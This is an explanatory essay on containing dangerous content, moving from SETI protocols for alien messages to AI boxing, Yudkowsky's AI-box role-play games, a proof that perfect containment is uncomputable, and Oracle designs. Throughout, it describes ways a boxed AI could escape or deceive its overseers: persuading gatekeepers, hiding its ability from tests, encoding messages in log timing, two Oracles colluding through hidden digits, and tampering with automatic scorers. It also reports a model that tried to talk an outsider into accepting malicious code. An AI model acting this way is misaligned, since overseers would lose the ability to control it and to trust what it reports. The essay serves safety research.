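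Under the Declaration, the discoverers of a possible signal should first seek confirmation, ideally from several facilities and more than one organization, with different instruments and methods. They need not disclose these checks until they have confirmed the discovery. They should then promptly inform the public, other scientists and the UN secretary-general. Their report should include the underlying data and any information content they have detected. Researchers should share all relevant data, analysis methods and code with the international scientific community, and store the data in at least two places. Nobody should reply to the sender before international consultations through the UN and similar bodies.

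Under the Declaration, scientists should follow best practices for the "safe, reliable, and resilient handling of data" and protect the evidence with tamper-proof records and "precautionary protocols." The Declaration defines neither phrase. In context, both are about preserving evidence rather than quarantining it, much like the write blockers and custody logs of digital forensics, which protect the artifact from the analyst. The rule against replies limits what people may transmit to the sender, but leaves open whether a conversation with a program from the message would count as a reply.

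Michael Garrett, who chairs the SETI committee and led the group that drafted the update, considers the concern about harmful content legitimate. In January, when the text was still a draft, he told Cooper (2026), in *Pluribus and the Alien Trojan Horse*, that the new protocols don't expressly address it, although the rules on archiving reduce the risk indirectly. *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) printed the September 2025 draft in full. That draft already contained both phrases, and the final version left them unchanged. Archiving probably does not reduce the risk, because two archives in open formats make a message easier to obtain.

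Garrett told Cooper that scientists might be able to study a downloaded program under quarantine, without external network connections. He added that there would probably always be some risk of such connections, because nobody could know what a program from a very advanced civilization was able to do.

In his 2026 paper on information-rich signals, Garrett explains why the usual order of events makes containment difficult. Researchers might first notice that a signal has structure, later extract a series of symbols, and only then begin to decode it. Meanwhile, other observatories need the signal's position and frequency to confirm it, and after the announcement anyone with suitable equipment can record it. In most realistic cases, the data or the means of obtaining them would be widely available before anyone understood the content, and nobody can recall content that has been widely copied.

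Garrett wants openness to remain the default because he thinks secrecy is riskier than disclosure. He suggests that the SETI community consider whether confirming a signal and handling its content should be separate decisions. Researchers have already presented draft guidelines on communicating risk and on scientists' safety, but Garrett identifies the handling of content as a gap. He raises questions about it but does not propose specific rules.

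### Could anyone keep a message secret?

*On SETI, International Law, and Realpolitik* (Wisian, 2020) summarizes a paper by Ken Wisian, a geophysicist and retired US Air Force general, and the anthropologist John Traphagan. Wisian fears that governments would fight over a message that seemed to contain powerful technology. If only about a dozen facilities could receive it, a superpower might think it could keep its own access and block everyone else's. According to a rebuttal by Wright and colleagues, Wisian and Traphagan recommended guarding telescopes and their staff with measures like those at nuclear power plants or biowarfare laboratories.

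Wright and colleagues argue that a monopoly would be very hard to achieve. A telescope that searches the whole sky at many frequencies is expensive, but once people know where to point and which frequency to use, a much simpler receiver may be enough. They put its cost at tens of thousands to millions of dollars, and note that many satellite dishes could do the job. Most of the stars that SETI searches target are at least 200 light-years away, so conversations would be slow and rivals would have centuries to build receivers.

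They also consider the proposed security measures self-defeating, since new fences and guards at an observatory could convince other countries that it had found something. They recommend publishing raw data as soon as technically possible, so that any gap would be noticeable. Two false alarms support their view of how information spreads. In *Would Global Conflict Follow First Contact?*, Wright told Cooper (2022) that the press had published the coordinates and frequency of a suspected signal from Proxima Centauri before anyone confirmed it. The signal turned out to be interference from Earth, as did one that the Chinese telescope FAST reported in 2022.

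Wisian replied that governments would act on what they believed about a signal, even if they were wrong. Michael Michaud, a former US diplomat who helped draft the 1989 principles, pointed out that a military listening program might find a signal first and keep quiet to avoid revealing its abilities.

The two sides are closer than their papers suggest. Wisian also wants a treaty and international facilities that share data in a way no member can interrupt. They disagree mainly about whether physical security would prevent a conflict or provoke one. Wright and colleagues have the better technical argument, but their point about slow conversations doesn't apply to a library that arrives in a single transmission. Wright conceded to Cooper that such a library was the one case in which a monopoly might be possible. Garrett adds that nobody needs a monopoly on reception to profit from a message.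 Rivals could all receive it and compete to decode it first, and large companies with powerful AI and their own ground stations could take part without having to disclose anything.

The facts that make a monopoly unlikely also make a quarantine of the message unlikely. Even if a careful government built its computer on the Moon, a hobbyist with a satellite dish could run the same program at home. The main exception is a signal that arrives once and reaches only one observatory, which could keep the recording to itself. But then nobody else could observe the signal to confirm that it was real.

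### The rehearsal and the risk of a false decoding

In May 2023 a spacecraft orbiting Mars transmitted a simulated alien message to Earth for an art project called A Sign in Space. Three observatories received the signal, and the project invited the public to extract the message and decode it. *Alien signal decoded* (2024), the European Space Agency's account of the project, reports that about two million people downloaded the signal in the first week. An online community of 5,000 needed ten days to extract the message, a pattern of white dots on a black background.

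People then proposed hundreds of interpretations. In June 2024 an American father and daughter, Ken and Keli Chaffin, sent the organizers the solution, an image of five amino acids. They had found it by running simulations for days. The artist who led the project, Daniela de Paulis, praised their persistence as "close to obsession." The intended meaning of the amino acids is still an open question.

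If the message had been dangerous and a quarantine had begun only once somebody understood it, the quarantine would have come a year after the two million downloads. The rehearsal is weaker evidence of how cautious people would be with a real signal, because the participants knew that an artist and a few scientists had written the message, so they had little reason to be careful.

Garrett expects another problem because many people would use AI to decode a real message. Machine learning is already good at recognizing how a radio signal carries information, but this doesn't mean it can interpret the information. A model trained only on human languages, mathematics and images may impose familiar patterns on alien data, and its decoding could be fluent and consistent but wrong. A persuasive false decoding of a harmless message could then lead analysts to a harmful decision. Competition would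 make this more likely, because the first team to announce a decoding would get the attention, and careful checking takes time.

A second team could decode the message without seeing the first team's result, as in the forensic procedure for verifying a match. Agreement would be more reassuring if the teams used different methods than if both relied on AI models with similar training, which might invent the same familiar pattern. Garrett suggests checking a decoding by testing any claims it contains about the physical world. If a decoded passage gave the strength of an unknown material, a laboratory could try to make the material and measure it. He warns that such tests could take years. They also wouldn't help with promises or advice, and a sender who wanted to manipulate people could make every testable statement true.

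## AI boxing and the role-played escape experiments

AI boxing deals with a more ordinary situation than Hippke and Learned's computer on the Moon. A laboratory has built an AI system and wants to find out what it will do without letting it do harm. Boxing means running the system in isolation, with only a few controlled channels to the outside.

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analyze the Oracle, a boxed AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. They find considerable challenges even in this narrow arrangement. Boxing is attractive because it is supposed to work whatever the AI's goals are, so the laboratory doesn't first have to solve the harder problem of giving the AI good ones.

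### A box that lets nothing out

The philosopher David Chalmers considered a perfect box, a leakproof simulated world in which people would create the AI. He concluded that such a box is impossible, or at least pointless. An AI is useful or interesting only if it affects people, and they must at least observe it. Once they do, information has left the box and influenced them. Some of these people can also open the box and have a motive to, because many of the benefits of a capable AI would come from giving it more access.

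Chalmers therefore wanted to limit what information goes into the box as well. An AI that knows nothing about people would struggle to work out how to influence them, but one that has read human texts could model their psychology without talking to anyone. Today's language models don't meet this condition because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing.

The argument shows that a useful box has to let out some information, but not that even a small amount is always enough for an escape. A lamp that turns green or red and a two-hour conversation both leak information, but the lamp gives the AI far less to work with. Chalmers thought a superintelligence that wanted to leave a simulated world almost certainly would. He still recommended simulated worlds for the early stages of development, because even a leaky one is almost certainly safer than giving the AI a body.

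### Building the container

*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) treats boxing as an engineering project. Its example is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can match people at most mental tasks, that learns to play Super Mario Brothers and whose only goal is a high score. Human players have found bugs in a Mario game that let them run their own code. The AGI might use such a bug to set its score to the maximum the game can store, then look for flaws in the software that runs the game and end up controlling a server, still in pursuit of points. Testing whether an AGI is safe could therefore be dangerous in itself.

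Many of the proposed requirements for an AI container would be familiar to a malware analyst. The container should have no unintended channels to the outside, return to a clean state after each test, keep experiments separate and allow exact repetition of a run. Other requirements address the possibility that the AI may try to mislead its testers. The AI must not control the logs, because researchers need an accurate record of what it computed. It also must not be able to remove or study its tripwires, which are checks that shut it down if it behaves suspiciously. An air gap meets few of these requirements, since it doesn't protect the test data or the hardware from tampering.

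A container can enforce rules about who communicates with the AI and how, but the developers have to choose those rules. Babcock and colleagues advise them to become stricter as the AI becomes more intelligent:

- Above some level of intelligence, nobody should have a two-way conversation with an untrusted AI.
- Above a higher level, people should handle even log files and metrics with great care.

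Unlike in a conversation, an AI gets no feedback from the person reading its log, but it still influences what the log contains. For example, if a laboratory records only how long each task takes, an AI that can slow itself down can control those times, and could encode a message in them over thousands of tasks.

The advice does not specify either level, and it is hard to measure where an AI stands relative to them. According to the same paper, an AI that knows it is being tested will probably want to pass, even if the test is for a property it lacks. An AI that expects stricter rules for high scores could likewise hide some of its ability. Developers would therefore have to choose the channel according to the highest ability they can't rule out, which may be well above what they have measured.

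### What stricter containment costs

Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, expect developers to reject measures that slow them down too much, especially if they have competitors. They divide containment into three levels by cost:

| Level | Burden on developers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Small, like adopting a software library | Virtual machines, firewalls, software sandboxes |
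| Medium | Noticeable but tolerable | Keeping the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs; extra supervision, tested with drills |
| Heavy | Severe loss of speed or usefulness | A few yes/no questions, with the answers securely shuffled before output |

The light measures are for code and would not protect researchers from persuasive text. Only the heavy example leaves the AI no opportunity to write persuasive prose, but it also removes most of what people want from an advanced AI. The medium level includes a less restrictive precaution, erasing the AI's memory of its researchers after each run so that it can't gradually learn which of them is lonely or ambitious.

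The guidelines also describe problems with the staff. Only a few people need to deal with the AI directly, so a laboratory can select and train them carefully, but those few may face extremely clever trickery. The AI might also get a message to somebody outside this group. A technician who doesn't know what the AI is could release it by plugging in a cable. Even an alarm can carry a message, so the guidelines suggest that a tripwire may have to censor the details of what set it off. Malware researchers, by contrast, usually publish what they find.

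Babcock and colleagues want to use a box while they test systems and develop more lasting kinds of safety, such as AI that learns what people value or helps its makers correct its faults. They do not think a box can hold forever. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) describes a general consensus among researchers that confinement is impossible to maintain. The two positions are compatible because the risk of release adds up over time and a test can be short.

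### Yudkowsky's games

The advice against conversation rests largely on a role-playing game. Babcock and colleagues cite the game, along with a psychological study of false memories, as a reason to think an AI could talk an operator into releasing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, devised the game in 2002 for people who told him they could always just refuse.

One player acts as the AI and the other as the gatekeeper. They chat privately by text for at least two hours, and if the AI is still in the box at the end, the AI player pays the gatekeeper a small sum. Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10 and against David McFadzean in July for $20, and both gatekeepers let him out.

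For these two games the players had agreed only on secrecy and the minimum time. Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules afterwards, and says he had kept to the AI's part of them voluntarily:

- The AI player may not offer the other player real money or make real threats. Inside the story the AI may promise anything, and it may lie.
- The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. Tricking her into typing the words doesn't count. If she accepts a dangerous blueprint or grants limited internet access, that doesn't count either, though a real AI could use it to escape.
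- The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up, but she may resist in any way she likes, including flat refusal and stepping out of character.
- The AI player decides the result of any test the gatekeeper performs in the story. If she asks for a week to think, the week passes at once.
- There is one gatekeeper, who has sole authority to release the AI and may not consult real friends.
- Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree.

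Yudkowsky explains the secrecy by saying that anyone who read the winning argument could decide it wouldn't have worked on them, and so avoid concluding that some other argument might.

People later offered to play for thousands of dollars. Yudkowsky accepted three of these games, after checking that his opponents could afford to lose. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped because he didn't like how losing affected him. At least one gatekeeper who released him still favors boxing where it makes sense, so that game did not include a general refutation of boxing.

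### Games by other players

The best-documented replications are by a player known as Tuxedage, who lost a first game in January 2013. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, published that September, reports two wins but only one escape, because Tuxedage won the first of these games as the gatekeeper and the second as the AI, against a gatekeeper called SoundLogic. Tuxedage played twice more later that month and lost both games.

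Tuxedage had also changed the rules. Yudkowsky's version let a gatekeeper type a single letter in reply to every argument, or read other websites during the game. Tuxedage banned both to keep the gatekeeper involved in the story, and these bans probably help the AI. The logs remain private, although one commenter reported reading them and confirmed that both players had followed the rules. Tuxedage asked $300 for any further game and another $450 for a win.

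SoundLogic's comments afterwards are among the most useful evidence from any of the games. Asked whether releasing the AI still seemed right, SoundLogic said no, but described the decision as more like a phase that lasted quite a while than a momentary lapse. A rule that nobody may open the box until the next day, or without a colleague who hasn't been in the conversation, might have stopped this escape, but the game excludes both precautions.

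*i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating* describes a game in which the AI player lost to an anonymous gatekeeper, who found the game uninteresting. One commenter said they would respond to a real AI's plausible arguments by thinking about them overnight and asking other smart people. Another said they would promise in advance to give the same refusal every time and accept being bored for two hours.

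Nobody knows how many games people have played, and accounts differ on how often the AI wins. Tuxedage believed that there had been a great many games and that the AI had rarely won. But Babcock and colleagues cite a series that J. Corwin reported in July 2002. A reader of Tuxedage's post recalled that in what seems to be this series, all gatekeepers but one let the AI out, though the reader warned that the memory was extremely fallible.

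### How much the games prove

Yudkowsky set out to refute people who couldn't imagine being persuaded to release an AI, and one genuine release is enough to do that. If the reports are honest, some people who had resolved to keep an AI in a box let it out after a text-only conversation. A laboratory can't use the games to estimate how likely this is, and Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence."

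Three of Yudkowsky's five games ended in release. The 95 percent confidence interval for the release rate would run from about 15 to 95 percent even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample, which they were not. For the early games, he wanted opponents who advocated boxing and couldn't imagine how an AI would persuade them, and SoundLogic volunteered partly out of curiosity about what such an argument could be. People curious to feel the effect of an argument may be easier to persuade than a security officer who would lose her job for releasing the AI.

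Yudkowsky won both games played for small sums but only one of three played for large ones. This is weak evidence for the conclusion some readers draw, that gatekeepers resist when something real is at stake, though the conclusion is plausible. If stakes made no difference and the three wins fell at random among the five games, he would win both small-sum games 30 percent of the time.

The games also lack a control condition, such as a group of gatekeepers who talk for two hours with an AI player who makes no serious attempt to get out. If some of them opened the box anyway, out of boredom or because it made a better story, there would be less reason to attribute the other releases to persuasion. Without transcripts, nobody can check for these motives afterwards. Some readers suspect that the winning argument was that a release would make the public take AI risk seriously. Yudkowsky denies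 using a trick, but readers can't verify his denial. Secrecy also keeps laboratories from learning which tactics to train their gatekeepers to resist.

The game differs from a real box in several ways, which don't all bias the result in the same direction. A human plays the AI for a few hours, and a much more capable system with months to study its gatekeeper should do better. The rules also don't count some victories that would count in reality, such as the dangerous blueprint. On the other hand, the gatekeeper knows that no real AI will escape if she gives in, and she can't protect herself by taking more time or involving colleagues. We can't estimate from the games how far these differences cancel out. Controlled persuasion studies, with many participants and a comparison group, are a better source for rates.

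The result would also capture only part of the risk. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) divides the risk into the chances that a person discusses a decision with an AI, that the AI tries to persuade her, and that it succeeds. The game makes the first two certain. On the second, Levy and colleagues report that a recent model tried, unprompted and unsuccessfully, to talk an outsider into accepting malicious code during a security evaluation in July 2026.

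Defenders of the game's importance reply that even a small success rate matters. If a gatekeeper gives in to one attempt in a hundred, stronger technical barriers can't reduce the risk from each attempt below 1 percent, but a procedure that requires two gatekeepers to agree can. If each independently gives in 1 percent of the time, the risk falls to one in 10,000. The risk is higher if both read the same conversation. Yudkowsky suggested testing committees of gatekeepers in future versions, including one in which the AI may speak to each member in secret.

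### Can a program decide what is safe to run?

A laboratory that distrusts its gatekeepers might want software to judge whether an AI is safe to run. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) proves that no software can do this for every possible program. The proof builds on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no general procedure can answer it.

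Let *R* be a program and *D* its input, which for a superintelligence would be the state of the world. The proof runs as follows:

1. Assume that there is a checker, Harm(*R*, *D*), which always finishes and correctly reports whether running *R* on *D* would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and then does something harmful.
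3. If *T* stops, HaltHarm goes on to do the harm. If *T* runs forever, HaltHarm never gets that far. It is therefore harmful exactly when *T* stops.
4. Give HaltHarm to the checker. Its answer reveals whether *T* stops on *I*. The checker would thus solve the halting problem for every program, which is impossible, so the checker can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as blocking a program if it would do harm and allowing it otherwise. If a system did this without error, we could tell whether any program would do harm by checking whether the system blocked it. No algorithm can decide this for every program, so perfect containment is also uncomputable.

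The proof is correct, but its conclusion covers less than the title suggests. *On Controllability of AI*, which is itself pessimistic about boxing, notes that the result holds "only for arbitrary programs." Every checker must fail on some programs, but those may not include the one in the laboratory. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) points out that although the halting problem is undecidable, an algorithm can still answer it for some inputs. For example, a program that prints the date and then ends will clearly halt.

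An example from Alfonseca and colleagues now illustrates this reply. They compare containment with the search for busy beavers, tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. In 2016, the best five-state program known ran for 47,176,870 steps before stopping, and nobody had yet proved that the roughly 40 remaining candidates would run forever. The general problem is undecidable, but in 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof that no such program runs longer and then stops.

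A laboratory can also use a checker that sometimes answers "don't know," and refuse to run any program that gets this answer. The proof's definition of containment rules this out because it requires the box to allow every harmless program. A real laboratory doesn't have to meet that requirement, so it can give up some useful programs and keep its guarantee for those it runs.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this by acknowledging that formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program has certain properties, works for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those for train scheduling. But they argue that such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for problems like epidemics and poverty. This may be right, but it is a judgment about current methods and what people want from AI, and it doesn't follow from the theorem. Their argument is especially strong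 for persuasion, because a checker would have to predict how a text will affect a particular reader as well as what the program will write.

Restricting the output avoids much of this difficulty. Suppose a boxed AI can send out only "yes" or "no," its machine switches off after an hour, and silence counts as "no." The laboratory then needs to make sure the box enforces these limits and to examine what its staff will do after each answer, but it doesn't need to know what the program computes or whether it would ever stop. If both responses are acceptable, the result is acceptable even if the AI is hostile and highly capable.

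For the security team with the suspect file, this condition would hold if "yes" only moved the file to another round of independent tests, but not if it sent the program straight to the engineers. The method also depends on having few possible answers. A 1,000-character text using only 26 letters and a space can take about 10¹⁴³¹ forms, too many for anyone to decide in advance how a reader should respond to each. Some Oracle designs therefore limit how much an answer can contain, while others remove the AI's incentive to influence whoever reads it.

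## Oracle designs that limit what an answer can do to its reader

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes two designs. The counterfactual Oracle earns a reward only for answers that nobody reads. The low-bandwidth Oracle can choose only from a short list of permitted answers.

Both designs have to work even if the Oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and at least one of its possible answers would eventually lead its readers to release it. Release would bring it the highest possible reward, so an ordinary Oracle would find that answer and give it. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the box itself is perfect, so the Oracle can get out only through its answer.

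### The counterfactual Oracle

Suppose an investor asks an Oracle what profit a company will make next year. The Oracle writes down a number without knowing which of two things will happen next:

- Usually, the Oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
- Occasionally, at random, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the company's actual profit and rewards the Oracle for accuracy. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure.

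The reward is

R = I_E · S(F, o).

*F* is the quantity in question, here the profit, and *o* is the Oracle's output. *S* is a scoring rule that compares the two. *E* is the event that the answer is erased, and *I_E* equals 1 if that happens and 0 if it doesn't, so the reward is zero whenever people see the answer.

The scoring rule has to be proper, which means the Oracle maximizes its expected score by reporting the expected value of *F* (the average of its possible values, weighted by probability). The negative squared error, −(F − o)², is proper. If the profit is equally likely to be 4 or 8, an answer of 6 is off by 2 in both cases and scores −4. An answer of 8 scores 0 half the time and −16 the other half, or −8 on average. Scoring by the distance between the answer and the profit wouldn't work, because every answer from 4 to 8 is off by 2 on average.

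The same reasoning works for any range of profits. Let *m* be the expected profit if an erasure happens, and *v* the variance, a measure of how widely the profit could vary. The expected score in an erasure is then

−v − (o − m)².

The Oracle's best answer is *o* = *m*, because any other answer makes the last term negative. This step relies on the erasure. If people read the answer, *m* could depend on *o*, but an unread answer can't change the profit. The Oracle therefore reports the expected value of *F* given that nobody reads its answer.

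The Oracle gains nothing by persuading people to open the box, because its reward is already fixed at zero if they read the answer, and nobody reads the answer if it is erased. The design doesn't have to recognize manipulation or keep answers short, and one erasure can cover many questions if the automatic system adds up their scores. But it removes only the incentive to manipulate, so an answer that misleads people by accident would still reach them.

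The automatic system must be able to determine the correct answer to every question it scores. An Oracle can usefully predict whether a medical treatment works only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. The operators also must not respond to an erasure by asking a second Oracle the same question, because the first Oracle could anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

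Training also takes many questions, because the Oracle learns only from erased answers. If one answer in a hundred is erased, the operators have to ask about 100,000 questions to collect 1,000 training examples.

### Predictions that make themselves true

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the counterfactual design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the prediction, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. If investors and consumers read it, the profit became

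0.7 × unread profit + 0.6 × prediction.

For the company that would earn 6 if nobody read a prediction, the trained network predicts 6, but publishing that prediction raises the profit to 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. In the experiment, the error fell to zero for unread predictions but not for published ones, because the network was predicting what would happen if nobody read the prediction.

A developer might try to correct this by training the network on published outcomes. After a profit of 7.8 it would predict 7.8, which would produce a profit of 8.88, and the next prediction would produce about 9.53. The predictions would settle at the value *p* that reproduces itself:

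p = 4.2 + 0.6p, so p = 10.5.

From then on, the prediction would be exactly right every year, but the company would earn 75 percent more than it would have without the prediction. An investor who checked the network's record would find no errors and might trust the network more, which could increase its influence. A record of accurate published predictions is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster describes events without influencing them.

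Only one prediction confirms itself in this example, so the network influences the profit but can't choose it. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) describes a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will read the answer. Because of how they would react, an answer of 10 percent would prove correct, but so would 80 or 90 percent. Any Oracle that gives a single number therefore has to choose one of these outcomes for her.

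An Oracle that maximizes its score may also have a reason to give a false answer. Suppose a bank's chance of failure is 20 percent plus 0.6 times whatever chance the Oracle announces, and the Oracle's penalty is the squared error:

| Announced chance of failure | Actual chance | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

The only honest announcement is 50 percent, but it has the highest penalty of the three. The Oracle does better by announcing a certainty it doesn't believe, and it can choose whether the bank will probably fail or probably survive. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) distinguishes the prediction that matches the forecaster's beliefs after the announcement from the one that maximizes the expected score. A proper scoring rule makes them the same when the forecast doesn't affect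 the outcome, but not necessarily when people react to the forecast.

A forecast can change the outcome it predicts by changing how people act. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) considers asking for a separate prediction for each action people might take in response. This removes that effect but creates another, because the predictions can influence which action people choose. To address this, the paper proposes making several predictors compete in a zero-sum game, in which one predictor's gain is another's loss.

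The counterfactual Oracle avoids the bank problem because all its rewards come from cases where nobody reads its answer. Heitzig objects that its answer then "describes the wrong world," since anyone who has the answer has read it. How serious this is depends on the question. The investor gets a prediction of 6 when the profit will be 7.8. But people who ask about future risks, as *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, want warnings that turn out to be false because somebody acts on them, so a warning should describe the world in which nobody reads it.

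Heitzig would let the Oracle influence people but not choose what to report. It would report a set of values under a rule that its designers fix in advance. In simple cases, the set is an interval. One end is the outcome if people get no information, and the other is the self-confirming value that repeated predictions would reach from there. For the company, the interval would be 6 to 10.5, as long as people who hear a range don't react more extremely than they would to any single number in it. The investor learns less from a range, but she can see how much of the profit depends on the prediction.

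### The low-bandwidth Oracle

The low-bandwidth Oracle chooses from a list of answers that its operators have already judged safe. In the strictest version, the list contains only "yes" and "no." Operators who want more general answers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only answers shorter than that, though nobody knows how to make that estimate reliably.

People read every answer, so the Oracle's reward can depend on what happens afterwards. In one of Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples, the Oracle names the stock that will perform best over the next week, and its reward falls evenly from 1 for the best stock to 0 for the worst. In another, it picks the most promising of several research projects. The operators fund that project and a second one chosen at random, and reward the Oracle according to how much better its choice turns out than the random one.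 They can judge this subjectively, so they don't need to define success in advance.

These answers can also be self-fulfilling, for example if investors buy a stock because the Oracle named it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the Oracle says anything. The worst questions are those where the Oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely by naming it.

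Each reward must also be episodic, meaning it depends only on the current answer and its consequences within a fixed period. An Oracle that maximized its total reward over many questions could spread a dangerous message across individually harmless answers.

Suppose the operators are confident that five-bit answers are safe. Five bits allow only 32 messages, so a person can examine each one. For a question with 1,024 possible answers, the operators might ask one Oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Together the two Oracles can send any of 32 × 32 = 1,024 messages, but the operators have examined only the halves. For example, one answer might select a file from a list of 32, and the other might select the computer to send it to. Neither answer does anything alone, but one of the 1,024 pairs could send a hostile program to the only machine on which it works.

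Using two Oracles is still safe if the operators can check the first Oracle's answer, give it its reward and shut it down before they start the second. If the operators can only judge the two answers together, both Oracles may be rewarded for the same dangerous combination. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore prefer problems that can be divided into small questions whose answers can be checked separately.

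### Five bits and a page of prose

A rough calculation shows how much a short list restricts an Oracle. A page of 500 words has about 3,000 characters, including spaces. Because English is so predictable, a common rough estimate is that each character carries one bit of information, which gives 3,000 bits for the page.

| Answer | Bits | Possible messages |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 2 |
| One item from a list of 32 | 5 | 32 |
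| Two such items | 10 | 1,024 |
| A page of English prose | about 3,000 | about 10⁹⁰³ |

The page holds about 600 times as many bits as the five-bit answer, but the number of possibilities to examine is far more than 600 times as large, because each extra bit doubles it.

The number of bits in an answer doesn't measure the harm it can do, since a "yes" that starts a machine can be more dangerous than a page about gardening. The operators must also count the bits in every other detail the Oracle controls. If it can choose among 1,000 distinguishable moments to reply, the timing adds almost ten bits, twice as many as the answer itself. Releasing every answer at a fixed time removes the timing bits.

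### Later designs

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text, replies and gives it rewards. If the operator presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets no reward for the remaining steps. BoMAI maximizes only the current episode's reward, so it gains nothing from changing the outside world after the operator leaves.

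Cohen and colleagues found a gap in this argument. A computer stores the reward in memory that somebody could later change, so the agent might trick the operator into starting a process outside that eventually raises the stored number. Because nobody has tampered with the memory so far, the agent's experience fits equally well with the hypothesis that its reward is what the operator gives and the hypothesis that its reward is what the computer ends up storing. Only the second gives the agent a reason to influence the outside world.

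Their solution is to make the agent prefer hypotheses that need little memory to predict events during an episode. Each hypothesis starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of memory cells it may use and β lies between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, ten extra cells reduce the weight by a factor of 1,024. A hypothesis in which the outside world stays frozen until the door opens should need fewer cells than one that models outside events.

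A theorem shows that with a small enough β, the agent very probably ends up using only hypotheses that give it no reason to influence the outside world. The proof assumes that sufficiently accurate hypotheses that do give it such a reason always need more memory than the truth. The evidence for this assumption is preliminary, and the theorem guarantees nothing about the agent's early behavior. The algorithm also needs far too much computation to run, because it has to consider an enormous number of models of the entire world.

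Even if all this worked, it wouldn't protect the operator's judgment. The operator decides the reward, so BoMAI has an incentive to be convincing, and to be correct only as far as the operator can tell the difference. Cohen and colleagues don't consider such deception dangerous, because operators who discover a faulty answer can follow the next answer with an episode that asks for the best argument against it. This is too optimistic if the operators act on the first answer before discovering the fault. The agent has no reason to cause harm outside its box, but a convincing wrong answer about a hostile program could still lead the operator to release the program.

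An extended version of the paper, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), proposes a variant that rewards the agent for improving the operator's own predictions. At the end of an episode, the operator states the probability of some future event. The score is the logarithm of that probability if the event happens, and the logarithm of one minus the probability if it doesn't. Suppose the conversation raises the operator's estimate from 50 to 90 percent. If the event happens, the score improves from −0.69 to −0.11, but if it doesn't, the score falls to −2.30. Confident false beliefs therefore sharply lower the agent's reward, but only when they concern events that somebody can later check.

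*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method meant to prevent a predictor from developing an incentive to influence its readers. The predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and its developers never reward, correct or select it according to the effects of its published answers. The data would record most texts as claims by somebody, so a letter calling a program harmless would teach the predictor only that someone made that claim. If there are several possible predictions that would each come true because it was published, separate software chooses among them by criteria that people can audit. It can also withhold an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it is too dangerous.

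Bengio and colleagues prove that the chance of training a dangerous predictor is at most the product of two numbers: the largest share of dangerous predictors among all those that fit the data equally well, and the factor by which training could increase that share. They argue that both numbers are small, but the theorem doesn't establish this. They also haven't yet specified an algorithm for labeling the data. Their guarantee doesn't cover honest mistakes, human misuse or prompt injection. Prompt injection matters most for quarantine, because a predictor without goals of its own might still give a harmful answer after reading a hostile text.

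### Cooperation, tampering and lost usefulness

The counterfactual Oracle's reward protects people only if no other Oracle influences what happens when its answer goes unread. Armstrong's post *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* describes how two such Oracles could cooperate without communicating. Each would hide the design for a hostile AI in the least significant digits of its answer, and that AI would give the other Oracle the maximum reward. An Oracle gains nothing from its own hidden message, but when its answer is erased, people may still be reading the other Oracle's. If each Oracle has a separate 1 percent chance of erasure, people read the other's answer in 99 percent of the cases that determine an Oracle's reward.

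Armstrong doesn't think Oracles will automatically cooperate this way, since it depends on how they make decisions and what precautions people take. To cooperate, each Oracle must predict the other well and expect its own choice to be matched. Rounding the answers would remove the least significant digits, and erasing all Oracles' answers in the same episodes would remove the benefit of cooperating. But a laboratory can't impose either rule on other people's Oracles. Low-bandwidth Oracles could also cooperate by each contributing a few bits of a longer message.

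Tampering with the automatic scorer is a more familiar risk. An answer that makes the scorer record a perfect result would earn the maximum reward without being accurate, and nobody would be reading it at the time. The design moves the danger from the human reader to software. This is an improvement if the answer is a single number in a fixed format, because a short program can check the format and calculate the score. It is much less of an improvement if a language model has to grade an essay, because the essay might persuade the model. The source that reports the true value must also be secure, because even a perfect scoring rule trains the wrong behavior if it uses a false profit figure.

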